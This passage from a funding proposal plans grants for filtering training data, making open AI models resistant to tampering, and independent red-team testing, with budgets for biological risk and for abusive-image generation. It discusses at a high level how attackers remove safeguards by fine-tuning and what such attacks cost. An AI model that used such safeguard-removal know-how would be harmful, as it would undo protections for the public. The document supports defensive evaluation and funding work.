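The funder would release later money according to what the testers found.

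| End of | Builders deliver | Outside testers must find |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Filters with published error rates; matched filtered and unfiltered models; two hardened models | The cheapest attack costs at least three times as much as on a model with ordinary unlearning |
| Year 2 | Improved versions on a larger model | Three specialists with $5,000 and two weeks cannot restore the chosen ability |
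| Year 3 | Final versions, with at least three outside developers using the filters | A team with $50,000 and two months cannot restore it |

In every test, the model would also have to stay within two points of its original general ability. The funder would choose the testers, give them full access and pay them a fixed fee.

The funder would pay the builders monthly. A team whose defence failed would keep that money as long as it had handed everything over, because the threat of losing it would give the team a reason to hide weaknesses. But the team would get nothing for the following year. In the third year, the funder would hold back $800,000 of the builders' $4 million until their models passed the final test.

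If both hardening teams failed the first test, their remaining $2 million would move to filtering, which would then have $10 million. If filtering failed too, the funder should stop paying for new defences and spend the money on testing or other kinds of protection. The year-two test is demanding for current methods, so the funder should decide in advance that it is willing to stop.

### If the aim is fewer abusive images

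A funder mainly worried about CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery should spend much less on hardening new models and much more on tools.

| Work | Less biological risk | Fewer abusive images |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | $8m | $5m |
| Tamper resistance | $3m | $1m |
| Independent testing | $6m | $4m |
| Tool maintenance | $3m | $10m |

A hardened new model would change little for committed offenders, who already have altered generators. Tools can do more against casual offenders, who depend on apps, hubs and search results. The $10 million could pay for free moderation software for image apps, better detectors, and a way for hubs to recognise banned models when someone re-uploads them. The filtering money would go mainly to removing sexual content from the training data of image and video generators. Video needs particular attention because researchers have barely tested filtering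 on it.

Until governments authorise direct tests for CSAM, the testing money could pay for indirect tests and for checks on whether tools will nudify photographs of adult volunteers. The milestones would also change, and the funder could have testers repeat AI Forensics' check of Hugging Face's most popular image-editing apps every three months. It would release the second year's tool money only if no more than two in nine apps still produced a fake nude, compared with seven in the original check.

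### The case for spending the money elsewhere

The main argument against spending heavily on tamper resistance is that attacks keep getting cheaper. Suppose a safeguard must still cost $10,000 to remove in three years. If better chips cut the cost of an attack by a factor of 1.4 each year, removing the safeguard must cost about $27,000 today. If better training methods raise that factor to 4.2, it must cost about $740,000. Current safeguards on small models cost far less than either figure to remove. Nobody will pay more to remove a safeguard than to train an equivalent model from scratch, so the cost of training sets a ceiling, and it is falling too.

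Other defences work whichever model an attacker uses. In 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for preventing and responding to engineered biological threats. *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* lists clean air and protective equipment among the things it would fund. These would also help against a natural pandemic, so they would be useful even if no one ever misused an AI model.

Money to address abusive images could go to police and victims. Thorn reports in its *2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) that 1,046 agencies were using its tools for identifying child victims in the first half of 2026, and that its products found about 1.4 million suspected CSAM files. These numbers measure activity, not how many children were safer as a result. But an investigator who identifies a child in danger can end real abuse, which no change to an image generator can do. Services that get images taken down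 also help victims after prevention has failed.

The reply is that these defences mostly take effect after misuse has begun. Masks limit an outbreak but do not stop someone from starting it, and removing a fake nude of a girl does not undo the harm done during the week her classmates shared it. Even a safeguard that only delayed misuse would give others time to stockpile masks. Coefficient Giving covers safeguards on AI and biotechnology in the same call, so it does not treat the two approaches as rivals.

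The critics are right that spending most of the $20 million on tamper resistance would be hard to defend on current evidence. But spending $3 million, with the option to stop after the first $1 million, is reasonable because either result would be useful. If tamper resistance kept improving with more computing power, developers could invest in it with some confidence. If it did not, governments would have much better grounds for asking developers to withhold the weights of dangerous models, and funders could more confidently move their money to masks, DNA screening and victim support.

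### Signs that a programme is failing

- The team that built a defence also chose the attacks and scored the results.
- Testers tried one attack or one dataset, or stopped at the length of attack the builders had trained against.
- Progress reports count training steps or blocked requests but do not give the cost of the cheapest attack that worked.
- After a year, no outside developer uses the tools in its normal work, however many people have downloaded them.
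- The hardened model is so much less capable that its own developer keeps offering the old one.
- The funder renews grants before the testers have reported.
- Every project succeeds, which probably means that nobody has looked hard enough for failures.
- The plan stays the same after a new model or attack has made part of it pointless.
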